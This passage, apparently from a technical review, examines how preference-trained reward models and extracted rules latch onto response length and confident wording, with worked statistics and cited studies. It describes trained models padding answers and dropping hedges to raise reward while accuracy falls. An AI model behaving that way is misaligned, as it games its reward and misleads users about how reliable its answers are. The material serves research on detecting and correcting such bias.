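If an AI model labelled the original pairs, a developer can test the same model on as many rewritten pairs as they can afford, using the original labelling prompt. They can swap the order of the responses to check whether the model favours whichever comes first, and repeat each question to measure how often its choice changes. Repetition doesn't cause fatigue, and a fresh session contains no record of the earlier answer.

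A consistent preference for padded responses would be strong evidence that length affects the AI labels, but it would not show that the people who chose the AI annotator wanted it to. To run this test, the developer needs the model version and settings used for the original labels, and the provider may have withdrawn that version.

The original annotators are rarely available. Public datasets often don't identify them, and people who voted on a website two years ago may have forgotten the prompts, changed their minds or become used to different models. Yang and colleagues had recruited 51 lawyers themselves, but their follow-up relied on 12. Most developers would have to recruit new people, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. At $1 per judgement, three judgements on each of 100 pairs cost $300 per feature, before any platform fees. That is affordable, but the results show the new group's preferences.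 How far they apply to the old labels depends on how similar the two groups are and how carefully each read.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

A few datasets include the annotators' written reasons, which make another test possible. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the HelpSteer2 dataset. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response apologises for not speaking the language and asks the user to rephrase the problem in English. The annotator chose the other response, which is longer, names the two words it does not understand and asks for more context.

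The annotator explained that the longer response had a more considerate and open tone, and that the request to rephrase "in English" was dismissive. A model given only the label could easily propose the rule "select the more detailed response", which fits the choice but not the annotator's reason for it.

Bell and colleagues use a language model to turn the written reasons into candidate principles, instead of guessing reasons from the labels. They then group similar candidates, summarise the most central ones in each group and score the summaries against the preference labels, much as inverse constitutional AI does.

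Their example is not typical, however. By their keyword count, tone came up in only 3.6% of HelpSteer2 annotations, compared with 25.1% for factual accuracy and 14.2% for directness. In another example, a user asked the model to explain a topic in depth but didn't name the topic, and the annotator preferred the longer reply because it offered a more structured and detailed plan. Annotators' reasons can therefore also support a rule about detail.

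The paper also reports that 80% of participants personally preferred the resulting constitution to one from the standard procedure. This is weak evidence that written reasons lead to more accurate rules, because half of the new constitution's principles came instead from people's descriptions of the values they wanted AI systems to follow, and many participants gave safety, ethics or fairness as the reason for their preference. When other participants rated the principles one at a time, they showed no significant preference for either set. Bell and colleagues accept that even with reasons, several constitutions may explain the same data equally well.

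In Community Alignment, 60.4% of annotators' written explanations matched at least one of four active features found by Movva and colleagues, and 33.3% matched at least one of four inactive features. Having four chances to match raises both figures. If the chances are independent, a single active feature matches about 21% of explanations and a single inactive one about 10%. So the features carry information about what annotators say they wanted, but an explanation usually does not mention any given feature.

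A mismatch doesn't prove that the feature had no influence. Many explanations are short, and people often misreport their own reasons, as Movva and colleagues note, citing a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. Someone who picked the longer response at a glance may sincerely explain that it was more thorough. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the crowdworkers who missed errors in assertive text probably wouldn't have given the assertive tone as their reason.

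For this reason, some explanations are more informative than others. "It was longer" is fairly believable because it is not an impressive reason to give. "It was more thorough" could come from an annotator who compared the contents or from one who only saw a bigger block of text. The second explanation is more credible if the annotator names something that only the longer response contains, such as the warning to keep the shirt out of the dryer.

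The way a study asks for reasons can also hide a preference for longer responses. *Tracing How Annotators Think* let annotators choose between "More Helpful", "More Accurate", "More Concise", "Less Harmful" and "Other". Annotators who liked a response for being short could choose "More Concise", but those who liked one for being long would probably have chosen "More Helpful".

The same study recorded what annotators read, which provides a check on what they say. The researchers blurred the text of 1,000 pairs, and three annotators judged each pair by moving the mouse over the words to reveal them. They were especially likely to skip the later parts of responses. An annotator who never uncovered the second half of a long response can't have chosen it for the details there, but could still see how long it was. If longer responses won just as often when annotators skipped the extra text, a shortcut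 would be the likely explanation. A developer would need new labels and special software to run this test.

A simpler follow-up is to show annotators a padded response they chose, mark the padding and ask whether they stand by their choice. Some may defend their first answer out of pride, so it is better to mix in pairs they have not judged before. The follow-up still addresses whether annotators endorse length as a reason or only respond to it, which none of the other tests can settle.

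### What each result suggests

The results in this table assume enough pairs to rule out chance, and "padding" means extra words that add no information.

| Test result | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| The rule's accuracy falls to about 50% on fresh pairs from the same source | The rule was a product of chance or of the extraction procedure |
| The longer response usually loses when the shorter one is more complete | Annotators wanted completeness, which usually came with length |
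| The longer response wins equally often whichever response is more complete | Annotators responded to length or to something else that comes with it, such as examples |
| The length effect disappears once a regression includes the model that wrote each response | The rule describes a difference between models |
| Padding makes people less likely to choose a response | Those people do not want length itself, and the rule probably reflects content |
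| Padding wins, and people stand by their choice after someone points it out | People want longer responses |
| Padding wins, but people change their choice after someone points it out | People used length as a shortcut |
| The AI model that labelled the data prefers padded responses | Length influenced the labels, whether or not the developers wanted it to |
| People reject a hedge when the answer is well established but accept it when the answer is uncertain | People dislike needless hedging and have no general preference for confidence |
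| Most written reasons mention tone or accuracy and few mention length or detail | The rule probably names the wrong feature, if the reasons are accurate |

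## Why these rules fail when the data change

A length rule may pass all of these tests and still fail on new data. Its accuracy depends on how strongly length correlates with preference in the pairs a developer applies it to, and that correlation can differ between data sources.

### How accuracy depends on the data

For a pair of responses A and B, let D be A's length minus B's, and let V be how much more the annotator likes A than B. The annotator chooses A when V is positive, and the length rule picks A when D is positive. The rule therefore predicts the annotator's choice correctly whenever D and V have the same sign.

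Suppose D and V follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and correlation r. Measured in standard deviations, V then equals rD + √(1 − r²)E, where E is a standard normal variable independent of D. If each pair is a point on a graph with axes D and E, the points lie equally in all directions from the centre. The lines D = 0 and V = 0 both pass through the centre and cut the graph into four wedges. D and V have opposite signs in two of these, which face each other and each have an angle of arccos(r). Those two wedges contain arccos(r)/π of all pairs, so:

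accuracy = 1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

| Correlation r | Accuracy of "select the longer response" |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 66.7% |
| 0.22 | 57.1% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.22 | 42.9% |
| −0.50 | 33.3% |

The length rule's 57.1% on Chatbot Arena corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, which is approximate because real differences in length are not exactly normal. But the rule's wording does not include r, so someone who reads "select the longer response" on a list can't tell which row of the table applies to their own data.

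The correlation can change for several reasons. Let Q be the difference in completeness between the two responses, and suppose that V = bD + cQ plus influences unrelated to length. If all three variables are in standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between length and completeness, then:

r = b + cρ

Here b is how much annotators care about length itself and c is how much they care about completeness. If they care only about completeness, b is zero, and values of 0.44 for c and 0.5 for ρ give the correlation of 0.22. A new model that pads its responses could bring ρ down to zero. The rule would then do no better than chance, even though the annotators judge as before. New annotators change b and c, and new prompts can change all three numbers.

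### New prompts

If a user asks for the capital of Australia in one word, "Canberra" is the best response, but the length rule picks any alternative that adds a sentence about Parliament House. If annotators always choose the one-word response to such prompts, and the rule remains 57.1% accurate on the others, its overall accuracy falls to 50% when just one prompt in eight is of this kind.

A mixture of prompts can also make a length preference undetectable during extraction. If a rule favoring longer responses is 70% accurate on how-to questions and 30% accurate on requests for summaries, a dataset with equal numbers of each gives it no net votes, and inverse constitutional AI discards it. A developer who later collects preferences from the same people on mostly how-to questions would extract a strong length rule.

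### New models writing the responses

A length rule might come from pairs in which one model wrote thorough answers of 300 words and another wrote thin ones of 100. A year later, the developer compares models that all write about 600 words. The rule still covers nearly every pair, because one response is almost always longer. But both responses now address the whole question, and the extra words in the longer one may be mostly repetition and warnings. The developer can't detect this change from the rule's coverage, only by collecting new labels.

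Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied an extreme case. To save money on annotation, some developers have the same two models answer every prompt and label the larger model's response as the better one. For a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as headings, the best rule based on that feature alone has an accuracy of:

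1/2 + |p − q|/2

where p and q are the shares of the larger and smaller models' responses that have the feature. If the larger model uses headings in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 50%, "select the response with headings" is 65% accurate. Nobody has expressed a preference for headings, because nobody compared the responses. With a new pair of models that both use headings 80% of the time, the rule's accuracy falls to 50%.

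The gap can also reverse between subjects. For example, the larger model might use more headings in maths and fewer in stories. The two gaps may cancel in the full dataset, but Curci and colleagues point out that a model trained on the pairs can still learn a separate shortcut for each subject.

The researchers also trained a small model, OLMo2-1B-SFT, which initially averaged 38.75% on four tests of instruction-following, truthfulness and maths. Direct preference optimization on a dataset of responses from many models, ranked by an LLM judge, raised that average by 4.80 percentage points. The researchers then generated new responses to the same prompts with one pair of models at a time. Training on these responses lowered the score by an average of 0.14 points across the pairs they tried.

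This comparison changes two things at once, since the new data lacked both the variety of models and the judge. In another experiment, adding data from more models without a judge recovered part of the loss for most of the trained models, so some of the difference probably comes from style features specific to each pair. Adding variety doesn't fully solve the problem, because if stronger models generally write longer responses, a length rule will fit data from many models too.

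### New annotators

Rules extracted from one of the two regional groups in PRISM can transfer badly to the other. Group A's rules favoured concise responses, while group B's often asked for detail. Findeis and colleagues gave each set of rules to GPT-4o and measured how many of each group's choices it matched, averaging over six constitutions per group.

| Rules given to GPT-4o | Group A's 30 choices | Group B's 80 choices |
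|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Group A's | 77.2% | 37.9% |
| Group B's | 50.0% | 61.5% |

Each group's rules did worse on the other group's choices than no rules. Group A's rules matched about 30 of group B's 80 choices, ten fewer than guessing would. The evidence that group B's rules describe group B is much weaker, because GPT-4o matched only three or four more choices with them than without them. The researchers also had too few pairs to set any aside for testing, so they tested each set of rules on the data that produced it.

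The habits of two models may also explain the gap, since Mistral-7B wrote every response that group A chose and Llama-2-7B wrote every response that group B rejected. The table is good evidence that rules from one set of pairs can mislead when applied to another, but we can't infer much from it about what people in either region like.

MultiPref gives a cleaner comparison because its experts and non-experts judged the same responses. The lowest strength for verbosity among experts was 0.30, and the strength among non-experts was 0.37. If verbosity applied to every pair, these correspond to correlations of about 0.45 and 0.55. Changing only the annotators made a modest difference, much smaller than the reversal in PRISM.

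The extracted rules can also change when the same kind of annotator is given different instructions. Findeis and colleagues extracted constitutions from 100 helpfulness pairs and 100 harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs of each kind. The constitutions beat GPT-4o-mini's default judgements on data of their own kind but did not transfer well to the other kind. Many of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke harmful responses, so the prompts changed along with the instructions.

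### Why more data from the same source does not help

A reward model trained on the pairs can combine length with whatever else it detects, which might let it learn that length doesn't matter. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility mathematically for direct preference optimization. In its simplified model, a response's score is a weighted sum of features. Some determine the response's quality, while others, such as length, are spurious, meaning that changing them alone would not change anyone's preference.

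A spurious feature can gain weight if chosen responses have more of it on average, or if it is correlated with a feature that determines quality. In either case, with rare exceptions, it keeps some weight even after training on unlimited data. Part of the error on new data therefore shrinks as the sample grows, while another part depends on how the data have shifted and does not shrink. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) add in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* that this can happen even when all the labels are correct.

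One important exception is that the two contributions cancel exactly when the model measures quality perfectly and the choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. This is why a logistic regression on perfectly measured completeness, as in the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, gives length no weight. Real reward models measure completeness with some error, which is enough to give length weight again.

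For example, suppose annotators always choose the more complete response, and a model's estimate of completeness identifies that response 75% of the time. Length correlates with completeness at 0.5. If everything is normally distributed, the model predicts the choices best by giving length about two thirds as much weight as its estimate of completeness. The table shows the results of using those weights on new data with a different correlation.

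| Correlation between length and completeness | Accuracy using both | Accuracy using only estimated completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (training data) | 77.3% | 75% |
| 0 | 72.1% | 75% |
| −0.5 | 66.7% | 75% |

Length is useful evidence on the original data, where using it raises the score by 2.3 percentage points. Using it lowers the score by 2.9 points when the correlation disappears and by 8.3 when it reverses. The model that uses length would still score higher on held-out pairs from the original source, however many pairs the developer collected.

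### Training on a rule changes the responses

The data can shift even when the prompts and annotators stay the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, notes that developers collect feedback on one distribution of responses, but a model trained on that feedback produces another. If developers reward length, the trained model will write responses longer than almost any the annotators saw.

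Suppose the expected value of a response to an annotator is:

value = 0.22L − 0.1L²

where L is its length in standard deviations from the average. Extra words help at first, but the benefit shrinks and eventually becomes a cost. A developer who fits a straight line to a sample gets a slope of:

0.22 − 0.1 × E[L³] / E[L²]

If lengths are symmetric around the average, E[L³] is zero and the slope is exactly 0.22, so the squared term can't be detected from the straight line.

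| L | Value predicted by the line | Actual expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 2.2 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.66 | −0.24 |

Value peaks at 1.1 standard deviations above average length and is back to zero at 2.2. If lengths are normally distributed, only about 14 responses in 1,000 are longer than that. The longer of two responses is better whenever their average length is below 1.1, so a rule that prefers the longer response is right for 94% of random pairs in the original sample. Once training has moved the average length to 3 standard deviations above the original average, the rule is right for fewer than 1% of pairs, even though annotators' preferences have not changed.

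Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original. With a reward of 0.22L and normally distributed lengths, full training raises the average length by 0.22/β standard deviations. A weight of 0.2 brings responses to the ideal average length. A weight of 0.1 makes them long enough to lose the whole gain, and any lower weight leaves them worse than before training. The slope is 0.22 in every case, so the developer can't use it to choose the weight.

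### What happened to length in trained models

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this shift in early models. The researchers trained reward models on three preference datasets, then used each reward model to train a version of Llama-7B with reinforcement learning. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack contains votes on answers to technical questions, and RLCD contains pairs of responses that a model wrote under instructions meant to make one better.

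To find out how much of the increase in reward came from length, the researchers compared responses of similar length before and after training, in groups 20 tokens wide. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Dataset | Accuracy of "select the longer response" | Average tokens before training | Average tokens after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 | 230 | 2% |
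| Stack | 59.6% | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 | 94 | 27% |

The length rule was least accurate on WebGPT, yet responses there more than doubled in length during training, and only 2% of the reward gain came from anything other than length. The 2% is uncertain because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, more responses had similar lengths, but the share was still only 15%.

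An accuracy of 55.7% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18 between length and preference, by the arcsine formula. The WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, measured across eight responses to the same prompt. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since random errors in human choices lower the first. But the reward model had learned little besides length, and it picked the response people preferred in only 61.5% of pairs. Singhal and colleagues found that the model learned fastest from pairs in which the longer response won. When the model was confidently wrong, it had usually favoured the longer response.

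Another experiment replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, which increased until a response reached a target length and then decreased. On RLCD, responses grew from 59 to 98 tokens, and simulated annotators based on OpenAI models preferred them to the starting model's responses 64% of the time. Without the KL penalty, responses reached 163 tokens and won only 51% of the time. The worked example has a similar curve, in which a moderate increase in length helps and a larger one cancels the gain.

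But length may not explain all of it. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave an average of 117 tokens and a win rate of only 52%. The trained model had a higher win rate with shorter responses, so training must have changed more than length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty also discouraged repetitive text, and repetition may have caused the fall to 51%.

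Newer reward models can err in the opposite direction and score wordy answers too low. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on school maths problems, using a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184 words) and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). An older model from OpenAssistant did no better than chance at telling the two original answers apart, but it usually scored the wordy correct answer above the incorrect one, apparently because it rewarded length. Several newer models became less accurate when the correct answer was wordy.

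The developers of those newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for verbose responses. The study concludes that such curation can create a bias against length. The assumption that reward models favour longer responses is therefore wrong for some current models.

### Confidence after training

Confident wording can be useful evidence because it often correlates with accuracy. Suppose a model answers half its questions confidently and gets 90% of them right, and hedges on the other half and gets 40% right. A rule favouring confident responses then has a good basis. If training rewards confidence until the model never hedges, without making its answers more accurate, its overall accuracy is still 65%. But the accuracy of its confident answers has fallen from 90% to 65%, and readers can no longer use tone to identify the weak ones.

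*Relying on the Unreliable* examined nine models released by 2023, including versions of GPT, Llama 2 and Claude, on multiple-choice questions. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers and 25% for guessing. Confidence was still some guide to accuracy in these models, but nearly half the confident answers were wrong. The models had been through several kinds of training, so these figures alone don't show that feedback weakened the link between confidence and accuracy.

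The same study tested how people respond when an AI's expressed confidence becomes unreliable. In its trivia game, participants saw an AI's answers to 50 questions about capital cities and decided whether to rely on each one. For 25 participants, the AI expressed certainty only about correct answers, and they made the right decision 97% of the time. Another 25 saw five confident but wrong answers among the first 20. They made the right decision 76% of the time in those 20 rounds and only 86% in the remaining rounds, although the AI's wording was reliable again by then. A few misleading answers can thus affect how people judge later ones, which could matter for annotators who label many responses from the same model.

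*Reward Bias Substitution* reports more direct evidence from training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the score from a recent reward model minus a penalty for each token. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%.

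In this experiment, confidence became less informative during training, even though nobody had set out to reward it. This is possibly because hedges add words and reward models tend to score them poorly, so a length penalty further encourages the model to drop them. Without the penalty, training with the same reward model didn't change confidence or accuracy, so reinforcement learning from a reward model doesn't always make a model overconfident.

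### From reward models to written rules

This evidence comes from reward models and from language models trained on preferences, so it applies to extracted principles only by inference. A developer might give "select the longer response" to an LLM judge, have the judge label new pairs, and train a model on those labels. If the judge follows the rule literally, it will choose the longer response in 100% of the new pairs, up from 57% in the original human-labeled pairs. The new labels would therefore push the model towards length much more strongly than the human labels would.

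In practice, a judge may not be so literal. Findeis and colleagues tell the judge in their standard prompt to follow the rules only "if they apply", so it could well choose "Canberra" when a user asks for one word. Judges also differ in how closely they follow the same rules. On AlpacaEval pairs with reversed labels, the same constitution raised GPT-4o's agreement from 26% to 70%, but Claude 3 Opus's only from 24% to 59%. The effect of a bad length rule would therefore depend on the judge, and a judge that follows instructions better could do more damage with it.

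### When a correlate keeps working

Some rules stay accurate when the data change. In the ICAI bias study, the response that was "overly general and vague" lost 70% of the time on AlpacaEval, 73% on Chatbot Arena and 74% on PRISM. These datasets differ in their prompts, models and annotators, and the rule favouring neutrality reversed between two of them. Vagueness probably has a more stable link to quality because few people want a vague answer, whatever the subject.

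Length can also be a stable guide to quality. Instructions for replacing a bicycle chain need a certain number of steps, and a response that omits some of them will usually be both shorter and worse. If users keep asking for such instructions and models do not pad their answers, "select the longer response" can remain accurate for years, even though no annotator cares about length. Moya and colleagues show that relying on a spurious feature does harm only when a shift in the data changes the feature's link to quality in the wrong direction. If longer responses are better even more often in the new data, the rule becomes more accurate.

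Confidence was still a useful sign of correctness in the 2023 models. If their average rates applied to two independent answers to the same question, and only one was right and only one expressed certainty, the certain answer would be the right one about 71% of the time.

A feature such as length or confidence is most likely to stop tracking quality when a model can produce the feature without the quality. A model can easily delete "I think" or add a paragraph of general advice, but it would find it much harder to give the steps of a repair in the correct order without knowing how to do the repair. A rule that rewards correct steps is therefore likely to survive training better than one that rewards length or confidence, provided the judge can tell whether the steps are correct.

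## Correcting the rule, the labels or the training

A developer who has tested a length or confidence rule can keep it, narrow it or remove it, but this changes only the written list of rules. Correcting the labels, or a model trained on them, takes separate work and can introduce a new bias.

### Keep, narrow or remove

Removing every rule that mentions length would be a mistake. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) present a method for removing the influence of length from reward models, yet they question whether human preferences are independent of length. People tend to rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, and some users ask for long responses.

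Their measurements also suggest that a simple length rule is too crude. They trained a small network to learn how a reward model's scores varied with length. Scores rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. The rule "select the longer response" misses this change because it treats the 50th token and the 500th alike, though the curve describes a reward model and not people.

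Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, judge individual choices by content. They accept a choice if the winning response has better content, whatever its length, and suspect length bias if the longer response wins with equal or worse content. This works for most questions, but not when length is part of the request, as when a parent wants a bedtime story to last twenty minutes.

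The right decision depends on why the rule fits the data:

| What the tests suggest | The written rule | The labels |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators want longer responses to certain prompts | Keep it, but name those prompts | Keep them |
| Longer responses won because they were more complete | Narrow it to missing content | Keep them, and add pairs in which the shorter response is more complete |
| Annotators used length as a shortcut | Remove it | Have careful annotators judge the affected pairs again |
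| The rule came from chance or from the extracting model | Remove it | Keep them |

To narrow "select the longer response", a developer has to name what the extra words provide. One possible version is "Select the response that includes information the user needs and the other omits. If neither omits anything the user needs, ignore length." This rule still favours the answer about the wine stain that warns about the dryer, but it no longer favours an extra sentence about Parliament House in an answer about the capital of Australia.

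A confidence rule could become: "Select the response that answers directly when the facts are well established. Do not penalise a hedge that reflects real uncertainty."

The narrower rule may well score lower than the original, because a voting model can compare lengths more reliably than it can spot missing information. A developer should therefore check some of the votes by hand before using accuracy to choose between the two rules.

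There is some evidence that a conditional preference works better than a fixed one. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, built a reward model with separate scores for quality and length, and a weight that depends on the prompt:

r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + w(x) × length score(x, y)

On WebGPT, the conditional reward model's accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 62.2% for an ordinary reward model, a difference that could be due to chance. The correlation between its scores and response length was −0.02, compared with 0.51 for the ordinary model. The results after reinforcement learning are more persuasive. GPT-4o preferred the responses of the model trained on the conditional reward in 37% of comparisons and those of the model trained on the ordinary reward in 28%, with ties in the rest. The preferred model's responses were also shorter, averaging 228 tokens against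 261, so a bias toward longer responses in GPT-4o can't explain the result.

### Deleting a rule does not change the labels

A constitution extracted from preference pairs describes the labels. Deleting "select the longer response" from it doesn't change the labels or any reward model already trained on them. A new reward model trained on the same pairs can still learn to prefer longer responses.

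Deleting the rule matters only if someone uses the list, for example to instruct an LLM judge that labels new pairs. Even then it may have little effect, because other rules on the list, such as one favouring "more detailed actionable steps", may lead the judge to many of the same responses, and the judge may favour longer responses without any rule. A developer who wants the judge to disregard length should say so in the constitution, then test the judge on padded responses.

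### Filtering, balancing and relabelling

The most obvious way to correct the labels is to remove pairs until longer responses win only half the time, but this can create a bias the annotators never had.

In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, annotators ignore length and choose the more complete response 70% of the time. The longer response wins 620 pairs. If a developer drops 240 of those 620 at random, longer and shorter responses win 380 pairs each.

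| Pairs | Longer response won, before | Longer response won, after |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response is more complete | 560 of 800 (70%) | 343 of 583 (59%) |
| Shorter response is more complete | 60 of 200 (30%) | 37 of 177 (21%) |
| All pairs | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 380 of 760 (50%) |

The average of the two groups' percentages was 50% before balancing, correctly indicating that length had no effect, and is now 40%. A reward model trained on the balanced data would learn to penalise length, because the developer removed wins that longer responses got for being more complete.

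Balancing the two groups works better than balancing the outcomes. If the developer keeps all 200 pairs in which the shorter response is more complete and a random 200 of the others, annotators choose the longer response in half of the 400 pairs and still choose the more complete response 70% of the time in both groups. But this discards 600 pairs, and someone has to judge completeness first. Giving the 200 rarer pairs four times the weight would avoid discarding data, although errors in their labels would also count four times as much.

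The same reasoning applies to filtering. A developer can safely drop every pair that an annotator judged in two seconds, whichever response won. Dropping only those pairs where the longer response won would bias the data towards shorter responses.

When Bu and colleagues balanced length in real training data, the reward model's overall accuracy on WebGPT fell from 62.2% to 59.1%. Its failure rate rose from 19.5% to 44.3% where annotators had chosen the longer response, and fell from 64.2% to 37.2% where they had chosen the shorter one.

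The first increase in the failure rate doesn't by itself prove that balancing removed something annotators wanted, because the researchers divided the pairs by whether the longer or shorter response won. Any model that stops relying on length will tend to do worse on pairs where the longer response won and better on pairs where the shorter one did. In the example above, a model that ignores length and always identifies the more complete response would agree with annotators on 90% of the pairs where they chose the longer response (560 of 620) but only 37% of the pairs where they chose the shorter one (140 of 380).

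The results after reinforcement learning are better evidence of harm. The model trained on the balanced reward wrote responses averaging 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. When GPT-4o compared these responses with those of the model trained on the ordinary reward, it preferred the balanced model's in 25% of comparisons and the ordinary model's in 45%. GPT-4o's own preference for longer responses may explain some of that gap. But the balanced reward model had probably been overcorrected, because its scores correlated slightly negatively with length (−0.11), as expected from the worked example.

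Relabelling keeps the same pairs of responses but changes which response is marked as better. The most successful published case is the Chatbot Arena experiment described earlier, in which Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 labels and raised a reward model's safety accuracy from 8.9% to 46.2% without harming its other scores. Those labels concerned refusals rather than length. The new model also still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

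The relabelling also changed the ranking of language models. When the researchers recomputed the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the time.

This method worked because a developer can decide in advance that refusing a harmful request is better than complying, but there is no such standard for length. Even reversing only the labels that appear wrong can go too far. In the worked example, annotators chose the longer response in 60 of the 200 pairs where the shorter one was more complete. If a developer reverses those 60 labels but leaves the opposite mistakes uncorrected, the longer response never wins in that group and wins 70% of the time in the other. The average falls to 35%, a stronger bias against length than balancing produced. It would be safer to have careful annotators rejudge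 pairs from both groups without telling them which labels look suspicious.

### Changing the training

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected reward models by adding counterfactual pairs to their training data. They took pairs in which neither response had a certain feature, used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected response to add it, and kept the original chosen response as the preferred one. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena.

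Miscalibration, the rate at which the models disagreed with the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. Most of the improvement came from vagueness (down 22.8 points) and jargon (down 17.1). For length, it fell by only 3.4 points, which could easily be noise. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and similar structure, and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed, so they would not have revealed either increase.

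Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection. Before the extra training, the models favoured structure about as often as people did, and flattery less often. The new pairs still trained them to reject both, because the response with the added feature always lost. A developer should therefore compare a model's preference with people's before correcting it. If the model is meant to ignore length, it would also make sense to pad some winning responses, so that padded responses don't always lose.

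Kim and colleagues designed a similar method for length. They rewrite one response to match the length of the other while keeping its meaning. If the preference reverses in more than half of these comparisons, they attribute the original choice to length and train on the reversed preference. They also add pairs of similar length in which one response has worse content.

By this test, length decided 23,651 of 49,861 choices, or 47%. This figure does not estimate human bias, because the researchers had replaced the original labels with the choices of a small reward model and had selected pairs in which the longer response had won.

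Their extra training raised one reward model's accuracy from 25% to 49% on Chatbot Arena pairs that a much shorter response had won. That is about what guessing would give, so the model had stopped favouring length but showed no ability to identify the better response. A language model trained on the corrected reward still improved. Its responses were a little over half as long as those of a model trained on the uncorrected reward, and its length-adjusted win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat was 37%, up from 19%.

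The method assumes that a rewrite can change length without changing content. It also assumes that any preference between responses of equal length reflects content, which would be false if annotators also favoured a confident tone.

### Modelling the bias

Instead of changing the pairs, a developer can include the suspected bias in the model of how annotators choose. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a term for each annotator k to the usual Bradley-Terry formula:

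P(k chooses A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ(δ_A − δ_B))

Here δ is 1 if a response has the suspected feature and 0 if it does not, and θₖ is how much the annotator favours that feature. The formula omits the prompt for brevity. If the annotator favours length, the formula attributes part of a long response's win to θₖ, so the language model learns less from that win and more from a win by a short response.

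The researchers first tested the method on a planted bias. They added signatures with gender-coded and race-coded first names to responses, then simulated 60 annotators who favoured certain names. Ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) raised the probability that a small model would sign with a woman's name from 0.50 to 0.96, while BA-DPO raised it only to about 0.55. Across both kinds of name and two model sizes, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the simulated annotators chose by the same formula the method assumes.

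The test on MultiPref used 30,847 human judgements from 227 annotators. A response counted as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The table shows results for the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters). R-DPO is an older method that adds a length penalty to DPO. The "accuracy gap" is the trained model's accuracy at predicting annotators' choices on pairs with a long response, minus its accuracy on pairs without one.

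| Training | Average tokens | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| None of these (starting model) | 289 | n/a |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 points |
| BA-DPO | 335 to 341 | 0.1 to 1.9 points |
| R-DPO | 311 | −4.0 points |

BA-DPO removed about half of the added length, and results were similar for an 8-billion-parameter model. R-DPO removed more, but its negative gap suggests that it learned to favour short responses. A gap of zero is not necessarily ideal either, because responses of very different lengths often differ more in content, which can make the better one easier to identify.

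The formula also predicts the same choices if a developer adds a constant c to the reward of every long response and subtracts c from every annotator's θₖ. The votes can therefore show that one annotator favours length more than another, but no amount of data can show whether long responses are better or all the annotators share a bias. In MultiPref, long responses won about 73% of the comparisons with shorter ones, and either explanation would fit.

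BA-DPO's default is to resolve this by keeping the feature about as common as it was in the starting model's responses, but the developer can set a different target. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative decision, since it can't be settled from the labels. They suggest that a small set of judgements from annotators known to be unbiased could help, but identifying annotators who are unbiased about length would require the tests described earlier.

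Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to separate spurious factors from intended ones before training the reward model. They assume that hidden factors generate each prompt and response and can in principle be recovered from the text. The developer supplies a measurement of the unwanted feature, such as length, and the method keeps only the hidden factors that are statistically independent of that measurement.

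Ng and colleagues prove that this recovers all the information in those factors, provided the unwanted feature varies enough to affect everything that depends on it. But the guarantee does not cover completeness if complete responses tend to be longer, because completeness is then not independent of length and the method classes it as spurious. The reward model would then ignore both length and much of what annotators wanted from longer responses.

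The paper also proves a version that doesn't require measuring the unwanted feature. It uses several annotators and assumes that each one's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors. Every annotator must care about all the intended factors, and no spurious factor may influence every annotator. If all the annotators use length as a shortcut, the method will treat length as an intended factor. The paper's experiments cover only the version in which the unwanted feature is measured.

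### When the pressure moves to another feature

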